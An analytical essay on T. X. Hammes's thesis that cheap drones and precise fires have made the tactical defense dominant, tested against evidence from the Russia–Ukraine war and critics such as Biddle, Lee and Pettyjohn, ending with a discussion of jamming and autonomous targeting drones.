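# T. X. Hammes on what the Russia–Ukraine war shows about drones and autonomy

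## Hammes's argument and how he reads the war

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and within a year both armies were using drones by the thousand. Many were ordinary commercial quadcopters that watched the enemy or dropped grenades. Writing about the war also often mentions two other kinds. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small craft that a pilot steers through its own camera, usually straight into the target. A loitering munition flies over an area until a target appears, then dives on it. Analysts disagree about what these weapons mean for ground combat. Some think armies will adapt to them, as they did to the machine gun. Others think attacking has become much harder than defending, perhaps for a long time.

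T. X. Hammes leans strongly to the second view. He is a retired US Marine colonel who commanded an infantry battalion and an intelligence battalion during his thirty years of service. Since 2009 he has studied future conflict at the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies. He has argued since 2014 that many cheap, smart weapons will beat a few expensive ones, and since at least 2021 that the same technology favors the defender.

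The first claim does not imply the second, because a cheap drone can be just as useful to an attacker. Hammes needs another reason to think it helps the defender more.

### Many cheap weapons against a few expensive ones

Hammes (2014) began his argument in *The Future of Warfare*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, with the rising cost of American weapons. In the 1970s the Pentagon answered the Soviet Union's larger numbers with better technology, and Hammes thinks that was right at the time. But costs then rose faster than performance, and the military bought far fewer aircraft and ships. The Air Force planned to buy 750 F-22 fighters and stopped at 187. The Navy planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers and cut the program to three. Hammes calls such forces "few and exquisite". They consist of platforms, the military's word for the vehicles, ships and aircraft that carry weapons.

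Hammes set the "small, smart and many" against them, and he expected civilian industry to produce most of the technology. In 2003 a hobbyist flew a balsa-and-plywood model plane from Newfoundland to Ireland. It steered itself by GPS for 26 hours on less than a gallon of fuel. The hobbyist had built 23 planes in case some failed, and the third launch made it across. By 2014 farmers could buy a drone that took off, photographed a vineyard and landed without a pilot. Hammes reasoned that software that could aim a camera could also aim a bomb, and that the parts (small sensors, GPS modules, microprocessors, digital radios) were on sale to anyone and getting cheaper. He argued that the drones didn't have to be reliable, because if half of a swarm failed, the other half might still overwhelm an advanced air defense.

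He supported this with price comparisons. For the price of one Virginia-class submarine, a country could buy 17,500 underwater research drones, which he thought would be easy to turn into torpedoes or minelayers. The price of one new bomber, if it cost about as much as the old B-2, would cover 4,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Tomahawk figure assumes that 3D printing would lower the price to $470,000 per missile, as Hammes expected. At the $1.1 million he quotes from the Pentagon's 2012 budget, the same money would still buy about 1,900. But a bomber can be reused, unlike a missile, so such a ratio is weaker evidence than it seems.

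Hammes takes his precedent from the US Navy between the world wars. In those years the Navy built 18 new battleships and only eight aircraft carriers, three of them converted from other ships. The battleships' main guns grew from 14 to 16 inches and their top speed rose from 21 to 33 knots, but they could still do only what battleships had always done. Aircraft in 1914 were feeble, and their crews attacked each other with pistols and once with a grappling hook. Yet by 1941 carrier aircraft dominated naval battles, and the newest battleships served mainly as expensive anti-aircraft escorts. Hammes argues that a mature technology costs a great deal to improve a little, while a young one improves quickly and cheaply. He compares the F-35 fighter to the battleship and the hobbyist's drone to the biplane.

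The analogy works better for timing than for cost, because a fleet carrier was a large ship, about as expensive and sophisticated as anything the Navy owned. Hammes drew the fairly modest lesson that, since nobody can reliably predict which technology will win, the United States should hedge by buying fewer expensive systems and adding cheap ones. He has since grown less patient. In *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out*, published in November 2025, Hammes (2025) warned that the main US platforms are likely to fail in a future war.

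When the journal editor Rich Outzen asked him in January 2024 how the forecast had held up, Hammes said the general trend was as he had expected, but the speed of adaptation had surprised him. His example was a Ukrainian drone with an outboard motor and a range of 750 kilometers. Ukraine lacked the factories for advanced synthetic materials, so carpenters built the drone out of wood (Outzen 2024, *Small, smart, many and cheaper*).

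### Why movement gives an attacker away

In October 2021, four months before the invasion, Hammes considered who gains when both sides have cheap weapons in an article for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly. He defines offense dominance as a condition in which defending in a battle takes much greater resources than attacking, and defense dominance as the reverse. An attacker can still win under defense dominance, but only by using far more resources than the defender. These definitions apply to the tactical level of war, meaning single battles, rather than the operational level, meaning the campaigns that link battles to a war's aims.

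In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) describes the advantage as shifting between attack and defense for centuries. Castles favored the defender until states could afford siege cannon and had the organization to use them. Rifles, massed artillery and trenches favored the defender again from the later years of the American Civil War until almost the end of the First World War. Then new infantry tactics, followed by tanks and aircraft, brought movement back. In his account, each shift depended both on technology and on a society's ability to pay for the weapons, make them in quantity and train people to use them.

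Hammes expects another swing because anything that moves gives off signals. A column of vehicles produces heat, radio traffic and a shape that radar can detect. Satellites, drones and ground sensors now collect these signals almost continuously, and software sorts them fast enough to act on. A defender in a prepared position can watch through passive sensors, which receive without transmitting, so it gives off very little until it fires. An attacker has to cross open ground to take anything, which exposes it. Hammes thought a defender might soon launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions at each attacking brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers.

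Hammes distinguished dominance from the benefit of striking first. The attacker picks the time and place and often does well for a while, but may run out of strength before reaching its goal. He warned that leaders who mistake this early advantage for a lasting one start wars they expect to be short. In the article, he examined land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the radio spectrum, and found the defense gaining in most of them.

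Hammes also names an exception on land, the war in the autumn of 2020 in which Azerbaijan attacked and defeated Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones did much of the killing. According to figures that Hammes later quoted, they certainly accounted for 563 of the 743 pieces of Armenian equipment destroyed. He explains that the attacker had modern weapons and ideas while the defender relied on twentieth-century ones. That seems a fair reading of the war, but it means that defense dominates only when the defender is up to date, and one can always say that a defender who lost was not. The theory gets a proper test only where both sides have modern weapons and know how to use them.

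The fighting in Ukraine in early 2022 was at best a partial test of Hammes's argument. That spring, the Washington Post columnist Max Boot asked Hammes about the war and quoted his reply in *Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance*. Hammes admitted that his opponents would point to "the incredible Russian ineptitude". He still thought the war showed that cheap, massed, precise weapons could make the defense dominant, even though Ukraine had few loitering munitions when it began. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the analyst David Johnson went further, building on Hammes's work to argue that Russia's failure to take Kyiv showed that the defense was dominant at the operational level too.

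### One target, from sighting to strike

Hammes gave his fullest reading of the war a year after it began, in *Game-changers* (2023), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. He names three new capabilities: connected command, pervasive surveillance and massed precise fires.

By "pervasive surveillance", Hammes means near-constant watching by satellites, drones and public data together. For example, a Russian howitzer in a line of trees some way behind the front could be found in several ways. A villager might send a photograph through a government chatbot, which almost half a million Ukrainians had used by the end of 2022. A commercial satellite might also spot it, since about 40 passed over the area each day by that December, some with radar that works through cloud and darkness. Or a quadcopter might find it, as Ukraine might have as many as 500 drones in the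 air for a fairly standard operation. Russians may also reveal their own positions. In one case, a Russian volunteer posted photographs of troops camped at a country club in occupied Kherson province, with the exact location attached. Ukrainian missiles hit the place, and the volunteer then posted a video of the damage.

The sighting must then reach someone who can use it. As the invasion began, Russia used a cyberattack to knock out ViaSat, a satellite network that Ukrainian commanders relied on. Within days Ukraine was replacing it with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Starlink had over three thousand satellites, too many to shoot down easily, and its ground terminals were about the size of a pizza box. Its narrow beams are also hard to jam, or drown out with a stronger radio signal.

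The howitzer's position goes through Starlink to Delta, a Ukrainian program that puts reports from many sources onto one live digital map. Delta runs on a laptop, tablet or phone. It also takes in data from NATO, and software from the American company Palantir helps analyze it. A related Ukrainian system is nicknamed "Uber for artillery" because it offers targets to gun commanders much as a ride-hailing app offers passengers to drivers. The commanders decide at once whether to take the target. Hammes describes this arrangement as a cheap, improvised version of a network that the Pentagon was still struggling to build, though much of his detail about Delta comes from Ukrainian officials and the technology press, who had strong reasons to present it favorably.

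The strike comes last. If the battery has Excalibur, a guided American shell, half of all shots should land within four meters of the aim point, and one may be enough. With ordinary shells, the crew may fire many times, and each shot helps the enemy find the gun. A loitering munition or a drone with a grenade can also make the strike. Precise fire therefore saves ammunition, trucks and gunners' lives, and Hammes expects cheap drones to make it available on a large scale. In 2023 that was still mostly a forecast. Only five thousand of the more than one million 155-millimeter shells the United States had sent Ukraine were Excaliburs.

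None of the parts was wholly new, and Hammes emphasizes their combination. A precise shell is of little use without surveillance to locate a target, and even good surveillance is of little use if the report takes an hour to reach a gun. He keeps the same scheme in *The Changing Character of Warfare*, a set of National Defense University lecture slides from about 2025, under the subtitle "Defense Dominates the Battlespace".

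### An old-fashioned war all the same

Hammes's brief is less one-sided than its title suggests, with a whole section on what had not changed. Over 90 percent of each side's equipment at the start of the war dated from the twentieth century, and the troops had trained accordingly. Cannon artillery was central, firing about two million rounds in the first year. Russian units ran out of fuel and abandoned their vehicles. Neither country had mobilized its industry beforehand, and Ukraine was short of ammunition throughout.

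Electronic warfare, the contest to use radio signals and deny them to the enemy, also mattered a great deal. Russia handled it badly at first, but after it pulled back to the east and brought in three of its five electronic warfare brigades, observers attributed most Ukrainian drone losses to jamming and similar methods. Hammes cites figures showing that the average quadcopter lasted three missions and the average fixed-wing drone six. He takes this as proof that armies need drones in huge numbers, but it also shows how much effort went into keeping even a few hundred in the air.

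Hammes argues that the small modern part of two old-fashioned armies can reveal the future of war, and he cites another precedent. In 1918 German stormtroopers and British tanks made up only a fraction of their armies, yet sharp observers could see in them how the next war would go. This is true, but the right fraction is easier to pick out afterwards. Hammes himself says that people also expected a great deal from cyberattack, another new technology, and that it had little effect on this war.

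### What the defender gains

Hammes argues in the brief that the new capabilities help the side holding ground. Defenders can get under a roof, put up camouflage or keep still. They choose when to reveal themselves by firing, and because they know the area, they can plan where to move afterwards. Terrain often forces attackers to bunch up on a few predictable routes. Long-range weapons let scattered defenders aim at the same spot, so they can "concentrate fires without concentrating forces", as Hammes puts it. Air defense works similarly. In the first two days of the war, Russia attacked 75 percent of Ukraine's fixed air defense sites but could not defeat the mobile launchers, and Russian pilots have rarely flown deep into defended airspace since.

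He supports the point with geometry. Armies traditionally protect tanks from missile teams by surrounding them with infantry. To keep out a missile with a range of *r*, the infantry must hold a circle around the tanks with a circumference of 2π*r*. For the British-Swedish NLAW missile, which Hammes says has a range of 800 meters, that is about 5,000 meters. For the American Javelin, with a range of 4,000 meters, it is about 25,000 meters, which no ordinary unit could cover on foot. These figures exaggerate the task, because a real screen would only need to cover the directions from which an enemy might shoot, but its length would still grow in proportion to the missile's range. The tanks also cost far more than the missiles. Hammes prices an NLAW at $33,000 and a modern tank at up to $9 million, so one tank can cost as much as roughly 270 missiles.

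Hammes expects loitering munitions to widen the gap, particularly those he calls semiautonomous. After launch, these find and attack targets without human input, following rules that people set beforehand. He wants them mainly because they do not use a link that can be jammed, and because no army could train enough pilots for a very large swarm.

Three companies paid for the brief: Maxar Technologies, the engineering contractor SAIC, and Elbit Systems of America, the US arm of an Israeli weapons maker. Maxar sells satellite images. Hammes praises its work in Ukraine by name, and one of its senior directors gave him comments on the text. The Atlantic Council says its authors alone are responsible for their conclusions. Hammes had also made the core of the argument in 2014 and 2021, before this sponsorship, so there is little reason to think the money produced it. A reader might still discount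 the more favorable passages about commercial satellites.

The brief is cautious on the central question. Hammes writes that the new capabilities could give the tactical defense "advantage—perhaps even dominance", and says that attacking will remain possible but with greater losses. His tone has varied since. In December 2024, Hammes and Montgomery (2024) announced a period of "defensive dominance" on land, at sea and in the air in *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-2044*, without the earlier "perhaps". A month later, in *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense*, Hammes (2025) placed the truth "somewhere between the two extremes" of continued offense dominance and a new age of the defense. The difference may be partly due to the audience, since the firmer version was advice to the Pentagon and the milder one appeared in a Greek defense college's review.

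He has also come to separate the levels of war more sharply. In the interview with Outzen, he said that drones had greatly strengthened the tactical defense, while long-range strikes had strengthened the offense at the operational level and perhaps at the strategic level, that of the war as a whole. For the strategic level, he cited Ukraine's attacks on the Russian oil industry. In their paper, he and Montgomery recommend moving first and fast to seize ground the enemy cannot give up, then digging in and making the enemy attack. They use the example of Guadalcanal in 1942, set out in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-44* (2024), where US forces got ashore quickly and left the Japanese to attack prepared defenses. Hammes does not think that armies should stop taking the offensive, but he claims that in the battle itself it is now much better to be the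 defender. The Center for a New American Security is more reserved than Hammes about how large a change drones have made. In *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), it judged that they had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine by evolution, not revolution.

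## Whether drones have made the defense dominant on land

Stacie Pettyjohn, who wrote the Center's report, judged the war by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich's definition of a revolution in military affairs, which requires a dramatic increase in an army's fighting power, often tenfold or more. Drones in Ukraine fell short of that. Yet in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) also wrote that their net effect was "to make the defense dominant". The two views are compatible, because a fairly small change in weapons may still favor one side.

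Hammes defines dominance by the resources each side needs, so his claim should be judged by how many resources an attack required and why, not by whether it succeeded. His critics mostly accept that attacking in Ukraine has required a lot of resources, but they blame mines, artillery, a shortage of troops and bad tactics, all of which long predate drones.

### Older reasons for a stalemate

Rob Lee, a former Marine infantry officer at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, made this case six months into the war, when the open-source tracker Oryx had documented the loss of 994 Russian tanks. Lee (2022), in *The Tank Is Not Obsolete*, pointed out that crews had abandoned at least 340 of them. The true share may have been as high as half, since Ukrainians destroyed many tanks after the crews had left. Most Russian soldiers learned only a few hours beforehand that they were going to war. Their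 columns drove toward the cities, often beyond the cover of their own artillery and air defense, and supplies could not keep up. They were also short of infantry. Russia had cut some of its infantry battalions from 460 soldiers to 345, and many went in at two-thirds or three-quarters of that reduced strength. Lee thinks artillery destroyed more of the tanks than guided missiles did, although missile strikes were more likely to end up on video, and that mines accounted for many others.

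Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (2022) that since at least 1917 it has been very hard to break through a defense that is deep, well supplied and hidden at the front, with reserves behind it. Armored attacks on such defenses bogged down at Kursk in 1943 and near Caen in 1944. The famous quick victories, like Germany's over France in 1940 or Israel's in Sinai in 1967, came against defenders who lacked depth, reserves, skill or the will to fight. On this view, a stalemate in Ukraine needs no new explanation.

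A wargame from the war's second month gives Biddle some support. Two Marine Corps schools simulated a year of fighting in three-month turns, and the Modern War Institute's *The Ukraine Papers* reprints the result. Russia ran out of the forces it needed to take a major city, and Ukraine lacked the strength to drive the Russians out. All the teams predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two sides negotiated a settlement. They reached this prediction by counting forces, well before FPV drones were common. But they did not foresee Ukraine's large gains that autumn.

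Justin Lynch (2025), reviewing Ben Connable's book *Ground Combat* (2025) for the US Army War College, reports that Connable coded 468 cases from 1942 to 2022 and found remarkable continuity. Infantry, artillery, armor and air support still dominated, and drones had changed tactics only at the margins. Lynch objects that the data stop just before Ukraine began using cheap drones on a large scale in 2023, which biases the result toward continuity. This is a serious objection because the dispute is about the years the data leave out.

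Connable also holds that drones have not yet made an operational breakthrough possible, according to *Ben Connable, Ground Combat*, a Modern War Institute review by the Army officer Antonio Salinas. That counts against anyone who expects drones to win wars by themselves, but not against Hammes, who expects them to prevent breakthroughs.

### How much ground the infantry must hold

Lee and Hammes disagree about whether infantry can protect tanks. Lee wrote that Russia's tanks would have fared much better with enough infantry, and with drones and scouts to find the Ukrainian missile teams. Hammes cited Lee's article in his 2023 brief and replied that infantry would have to secure a perimeter of 5,000 meters against the NLAW and 25,000 meters against the Javelin.

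A real screen would cover only part of such a circle. If it covered a third, with one soldier every ten meters, the line against the NLAW would be about 1,700 meters long and need 170 soldiers, which one of Lee's reduced battalions could supply. Against the Javelin, the line would be about 8,400 meters long and need 840 soldiers, more than two of those battalions even at full strength. So Hammes is roughly right about the Javelin and wrong about the NLAW.

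Terrain also helps the attacker. A Javelin gunner has to see the tank before firing, and woods, buildings and low hills often block the view long before 4,000 meters. Connable, in Salinas's account, stresses that terrain limits which weapons an army can use and at what range. The infantry may only need to check the places with a clear view of the road. But tanks on a road form a line, so every kilometer of column adds two kilometers of perimeter to protect. The rear is not always safe either. In the first days of the war, Ukrainian teams in off-road vehicles attacked Russian supply units far behind the leading troops.

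Hammes's argument works better for FPV drones, which had hardly appeared when he made it. The pilot can sit in a trench or a cellar and never see the tank directly. Hammes's National Defense University slides list a range of 10 to 15 kilometers for a homemade $400 model. A circle with a 10-kilometer radius is 63 kilometers around, and hills shrink it much less because the drone can fly over them. No infantry screen could cover that perimeter, so the tanks need other protection, such as jamming, added armor or attacks on the pilots.

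### From hundreds of drones to millions

The brief describes a much smaller drone war than the one that followed. With 500 drones in an operation and an average life of three missions, Ukraine would lose about 167 each time they all flew. If they flew once a day, it would need about 5,000 replacements a month.

FPV drones became common in the autumn and winter of 2023. In March 2024, Pettyjohn wrote that they cost about $400 each and that Russia was already making more of them than Ukraine, which had built them first. In an interview with Outzen in January 2024, Hammes said that Ukraine aimed to produce 100,000 drones of all types a month and Russia two million a year, a goal Russia had not yet reached. Ukraine seems to have met its goal. Its forces received over 1.2 million Ukrainian-made drones in 2024, according to Reader Supported News' *Russia Is Losing the War of Attrition*, and the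 country aimed to make four million in 2025. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), a single Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month. The whole United States makes about 50,000 standard artillery shells a month. Davis calculates that one Javelin costs as much as 130 FPV drones, which would make 13 successful strikes even if only one drone in ten succeeded.

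The share of losses that people attribute to drones has also grown. In his slides, Hammes credits drones with 42 percent of the Russian tanks destroyed in summer 2023 and 90 percent of vehicle kills in early 2024. The article on Reader Supported News cites an estimate that drones caused 70 percent of Russian losses by 2025. In August 2026, a Ukrainian defense source told the writer Crispin Burke that drones caused 97.8 percent of Russian battlefield casualties (Burke 2026, *August in Ukraine*).

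These figures aren't directly comparable, since some count vehicles and others count people, and the last comes from one side in the war. They probably also overstate the drones' share. Lee's point about missile videos applies even more to drones, which carry their own cameras. Many kills also involve more than one weapon. Pettyjohn describes FPV drones that stop a tank so that artillery can destroy it, and a tally may credit either weapon. Still, the trend is too strong for these problems to account for it.

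Pettyjohn's main argument for evolution is therefore weaker now than when she made it in March 2024. She called artillery the dominant weapon of the war and explained why small drones couldn't replace it. A standard American shell holds almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carries about three. Guns can also fire in large salvos, whereas each drone needed its own skilled pilot. She was right about these limits, but millions of cheap drones seem to have made up for much of the difference.

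Drones haven't made older weapons useless. Experts told Burke that a modern tank can take ten to twenty FPV hits before it is disabled, and one tank survived more than fifty. Many drones fail to explode or never reach their targets. Darkness and bad weather ground others, while a Ukrainian officer said that "artillery works all the time".

### Whether the attacker suffers more

Even if drones caused every casualty in the war, that would not show that they favor the defender. Davis thinks the real change is that drones endanger any large group of soldiers, whichever side it is on, and that the argument over attack and defense misses this. He begins with Frederick Lanchester, who modeled battles mathematically during the First World War. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at them. Fighting strength then rises with the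 square of numbers, so a force twice as large is four times as strong, and a commander should concentrate his forces. The naval officer Wayne Hughes later showed that missiles change this. If one salvo can destroy several ships, a concentrated fleet may lose most of its strength before it fires, and a weaker but scattered enemy can win.

Davis applies Hughes's model to the approach and Lanchester's to the assault. Troops have to scatter while enemy drones can reach them, come together briefly to take the objective, and then scatter again. The defender also needs numbers to hold a position, but can often gather them under a roof, while the attacker has to cross open ground. Davis's theory is therefore closer to Hammes's than Davis suggests.

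The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh provides better evidence for Davis. Lee points out that Azerbaijani drones made it very hard for the Armenians to use tanks to reinforce their positions or counterattack. Azerbaijan then broke through with its own tanks in the flat south. Drones helped the attacker by restricting the defender's movement. Hammes's slides contain a similar case, though he apparently did not notice it. Drones destroyed Russian tanks in the summer of 2023, when the Russian army was largely on the defensive.

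### Four years of offensives

Johnson (2022) warned in late August, in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part II*, that Ukraine would suffer in attack as Russia had unless the Russians were thoroughly exhausted. Within weeks, Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometers around Kharkiv in less than a fortnight, with tanks playing a major role. But Johnson's warning held for over a month at Kherson in the south, where Ukrainian troops attacked with heavy losses and gained little ground until October.

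Biddle rightly argues that technology can't explain the difference between the two battles, because the same two armies fought both in the same season with much the same weapons. Russia had put its better units into deep positions at Kherson and left Kharkiv to weaker troops in a thin line. This contrast is the best single piece of evidence against defense dominance as Hammes described it in 2021 and 2023. It is weaker evidence about the present front, because FPV drones were still rare in 2022.

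Nearly every theory in this debate can explain why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed in the summer of 2023. The Russians had built deep, prepared defenses by late spring, and Biddle argues in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* that the conditions that had allowed breakthroughs the year before were gone. Two US Army veterans, Rutter and Paul, add in *Why Mechanized Warfare Will Still Be Decisive in the Next Land War* (2026) that Ukrainian troops lacked training and that ammunition and recovery vehicles lagged behind the advance. They also say that the Russians saw the attack coming, which is Hammes's explanation. FPV drones spread mostly after the counteroffensive, so its failure is weak evidence about them in particular.

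In August 2024, when both sides had large numbers of drones, Ukraine surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region. Rutter and Paul consider this proof that armored attacks can still work. By their account, Ukraine found a weak point in the border defenses and briefly disabled Russian sensors and communications. Biddle would stress the weak point. Hammes could reply that the need to disable the defender's sensors first shows how much they matter. The success was also temporary, and Rutter and Paul call it an exception.

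Their article defends mechanized warfare but makes large concessions. Rutter commanded a battalion in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which an American division drove 350 miles to Baghdad and the regime fell in 21 days. He and Paul now write that the limits on such attacks are structural rather than temporary. By January 2026, they say, armored vehicles in Ukraine rarely reached the front line. They call mechanized warfare "conditional, not obsolete", since it depends on brief openings that an army must create by deception, jamming and concentrated fire. They expect those openings to become fewer and shorter. If attacking takes that much preparation, it is already much harder than defending, which is close to what Hammes means by defense dominance.

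In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) concede less. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated the battlefield because the Roman state that had trained good infantry was gone. Similarly, they argue that drones are effective in Ukraine because Russia can't coordinate tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, and never won control of the air. They say a better army would overrun the drone pilots or bomb them, reducing drones to "deadly nuisances". The two took a bolder view of drones in 2025 and say they have changed their minds.

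Their argument concentrates on Russia's failings, but Ukraine's 2023 attack also failed. They would have to say that both armies maneuver badly, which is possible, since neither controlled the air. Burke cites a newspaper account of a recent exercise in Germany in which a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out an American armored brigade. An exercise is much weaker evidence than a battle, but this one also counts against their argument, because the losing army prides itself on maneuver.

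### Three or four Russians for every Ukrainian

If defending is easier than attacking, attackers should suffer more casualties. In the interview with Outzen, Hammes said that Ukraine was inflicting "three or four times as many casualties on attacking Russian forces". He was answering a question about whether Russia was winning the drone war, and he agreed that Russia was making more drones. If Ukraine was really inflicting several times as many casualties with fewer drones, then being on the defensive must have helped it a great deal.

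The figure is poorly sourced, however. Hammes attributed it only to "both Russian and Ukrainian sources" and named none. Governments at war hide their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's, so a ratio that combines their claims can be badly wrong in either direction. It is also unclear whether he meant only casualties in Russian assaults or casualties across the whole war.

Even if the ratio is correct, it could have causes other than drones. Salinas and LeVay describe a Russian tradition, going back to the Second World War, of relying on mass and endurance and accepting heavy losses. An army that sends poorly trained infantry against trenches would lose more soldiers than the defender even without drones, and minefields and artillery would have the same effect. Hammes called the ratio typical, "an advantage to the defender". If attackers typically lose three or four times as many soldiers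 as defenders, the ratio is not evidence of anything new in this war.

A better test would compare the same armies with their roles reversed. If Ukraine also lost several times as many soldiers as Russia when it attacked in 2023, then Russia's heavy losses came from attacking. If it didn't, they probably came from Russian methods. Isolating the effect of drones would also require loss ratios for similar attacks before and after the winter of 2023.

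Hammes's published views have not moved steadily in one direction since that interview. In *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?*, a book chapter that his institute announced in October 2024, Hammes (2024) credited the defender with "major advantages" and asked whether land warfare was entering another period of defense dominance. His statements the following winter varied, with some firmer and others milder.

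### What would tell the explanations apart

Bad weather offers a natural experiment because it can ground drones, while mines and trenches work just as well in fog. Pettyjohn, citing the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady, says that attacks remain feasible when conditions keep drones from flying. If attacks on the same stretch of front regularly succeed in fog and fail under clear skies, drones account for most of the defender's advantage. If the weather makes little difference, Biddle's deep defenses explain more of it.

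Salinas and LeVay note that no two large forces with many drones have yet met on the move, before either could dig in. In such a battle, Hammes would expect the side that stopped first and hid to have the advantage. Salinas and LeVay would expect the better-trained army to win, whether it was attacking or not.

The best test may be a thin line with plenty of drones behind it. Biddle's theory implies that a competent attacker can break through a shallow defense that has no reserves, while Hammes thinks a few scattered defenders can hold because their weapons can all reach the same spot. The front since 2024 has roughly matched this case. Hammes told Outzen that by January of that year both armies were already struggling to recruit for the traditional combat arms, and Rutter and Paul find that neither side has made many major or lasting breakthroughs. This evidence somewhat favors Hammes. But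 Salinas and LeVay could answer that the Russian army is too clumsy to exploit a thin line, and only an attack by a well-trained army with control of the air would test that objection.

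## Whether jamming makes autonomous weapons necessary

A few scattered defenders can hold a line with drones only if the drones reach their targets, and in 2022 Russian jamming stopped a great many of them. Hammes thinks jamming will push armies toward weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Whether he is right depends on what jamming interrupts and what other ways armies have to get around it.

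### The pilot's link and the satellite's signal

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the signal. Many drones also work out their position using signals from GPS or similar satellites. Those signals travel about 20,000 kilometers and are very faint when they arrive, so even a modest transmitter near the ground can overpower them. A transmitter can also imitate the satellite signals, which is called spoofing, to make the drone miscalculate its position.

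Drones differ in which signal they need. An FPV pilot flies by sight and can manage without GPS, but not without the link to the drone. A long-range drone sent to strike a power station needs no pilot, because it has the station's coordinates from the start, but it must be able to determine its own position. Picking targets and navigating without satellites are therefore separate capabilities, and a drone can have either one without the other.

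Jamming is now routine on both sides. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian electronic warfare system near the Belarusian border that helps keep Russian drones away from Kyiv. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by Petraeus, a retired US general, and Flanagan, reports that Ukrainian crews closer to the fighting launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

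### Hammes's two reasons

In his 2023 brief, Hammes wanted autonomy both to escape jamming and to avoid having to train thousands of pilots. The argument about pilots is weaker than it looks. By Hammes's own figure, Ukraine had trained 10,000 of them by November 2023. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that crews in Ukraine launch 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month. Even if Ukraine launched all of them with only those 10,000 pilots, each pilot would fly an average of 20 a month, or fewer than one a day. Because a pilot can fly many drones one after another, the number of pilots limits drone use only when a commander wants thousands in the air at once. Hammes has this kind of attack in mind, but neither army has fought that way so far.

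Hammes conceded that most drones still relied on GPS, so jamming could defeat them even if they needed no link to a pilot. He expected industry to fix this, partly because delivery drones must navigate between tall buildings, where satellite reception is poor. He was right that the problem could be solved, since Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, as Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

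### What "semiautonomous" means

Hammes describes the weapons he wants as semiautonomous, although they choose their own targets after launch. In a note to the brief, he says that fully autonomous weapons "simply do not and cannot exist", because people must design and program every weapon and set its rules before launch.

The common definition of autonomous weapons is machines that "independently select and engage targets without human intervention", as the host put it in the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), a talk with the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre. The Pentagon similarly calls a weapon autonomous if it selects the target itself and semiautonomous if an operator does.

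Hammes is right that people make decisions before any launch, but they also make decisions before laying a landmine. His term "semi-autonomous" therefore can't separate a drone that a person aims from one that aims itself, which is the difference in dispute. The term also makes his evidence look stronger than it is. In the brief, he credits "semi-autonomous munitions" with exceptional success in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, yet people chose the targets for most of the drones that did the damage. Hammes dropped this usage seven months later, when he wrote in *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that the United States has had fully autonomous weapons since at least 1979.

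### Who was choosing the targets by late 2026

In January 2024, Hammes told Outzen that Ukraine was seeing "early forms of largely autonomous" drones and swarms. He said some were fully autonomous after launch but didn't name any.

Two years later, people were still flying nearly all of the war's drones. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that drones able to find and strike targets without continuous control numbered in the thousands, among millions that needed a pilot. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, and Ukraine alone assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025, such drones made up less than a third of one percent of the total. The Institute for the Study of War had earlier judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

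Swarms were even further off. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones before sending in infantry. The machines did not communicate with each other. Their pilots sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed each move by hand. Russian jamming stopped none of the machines, which Petraeus and Flanagan attribute to careful planning and disciplined communications. In 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position with robots and drones alone, but The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that "unmanned" doesn't mean "autonomous".

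Automation of the last stretch of the flight did spread. The pilot still finds and marks the target, but software then tracks it in the image and steers the drone in. This helps because vehicles and trenches often have their own jammers, so the link tends to fail just before impact. *Ukranian Drones* recounts a 2025 case in which pilots had repeatedly missed a building that Russian soldiers were using. A drone called Bumblebee then lost contact with its crew, corrected its own course and speed, and hit an outside wall. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, says that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent.

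Reports of machines choosing their own targets are rarer, and the best-known one is hard to check. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Ten drones flew toward the Russian lines, cut their links and searched for targets with onboard AI. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and the drones sent back no video. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test (Mako 2026, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*), and Kokhanovskyy says that Ukraine never adopted the method more widely. Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban, according to *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator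 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware).

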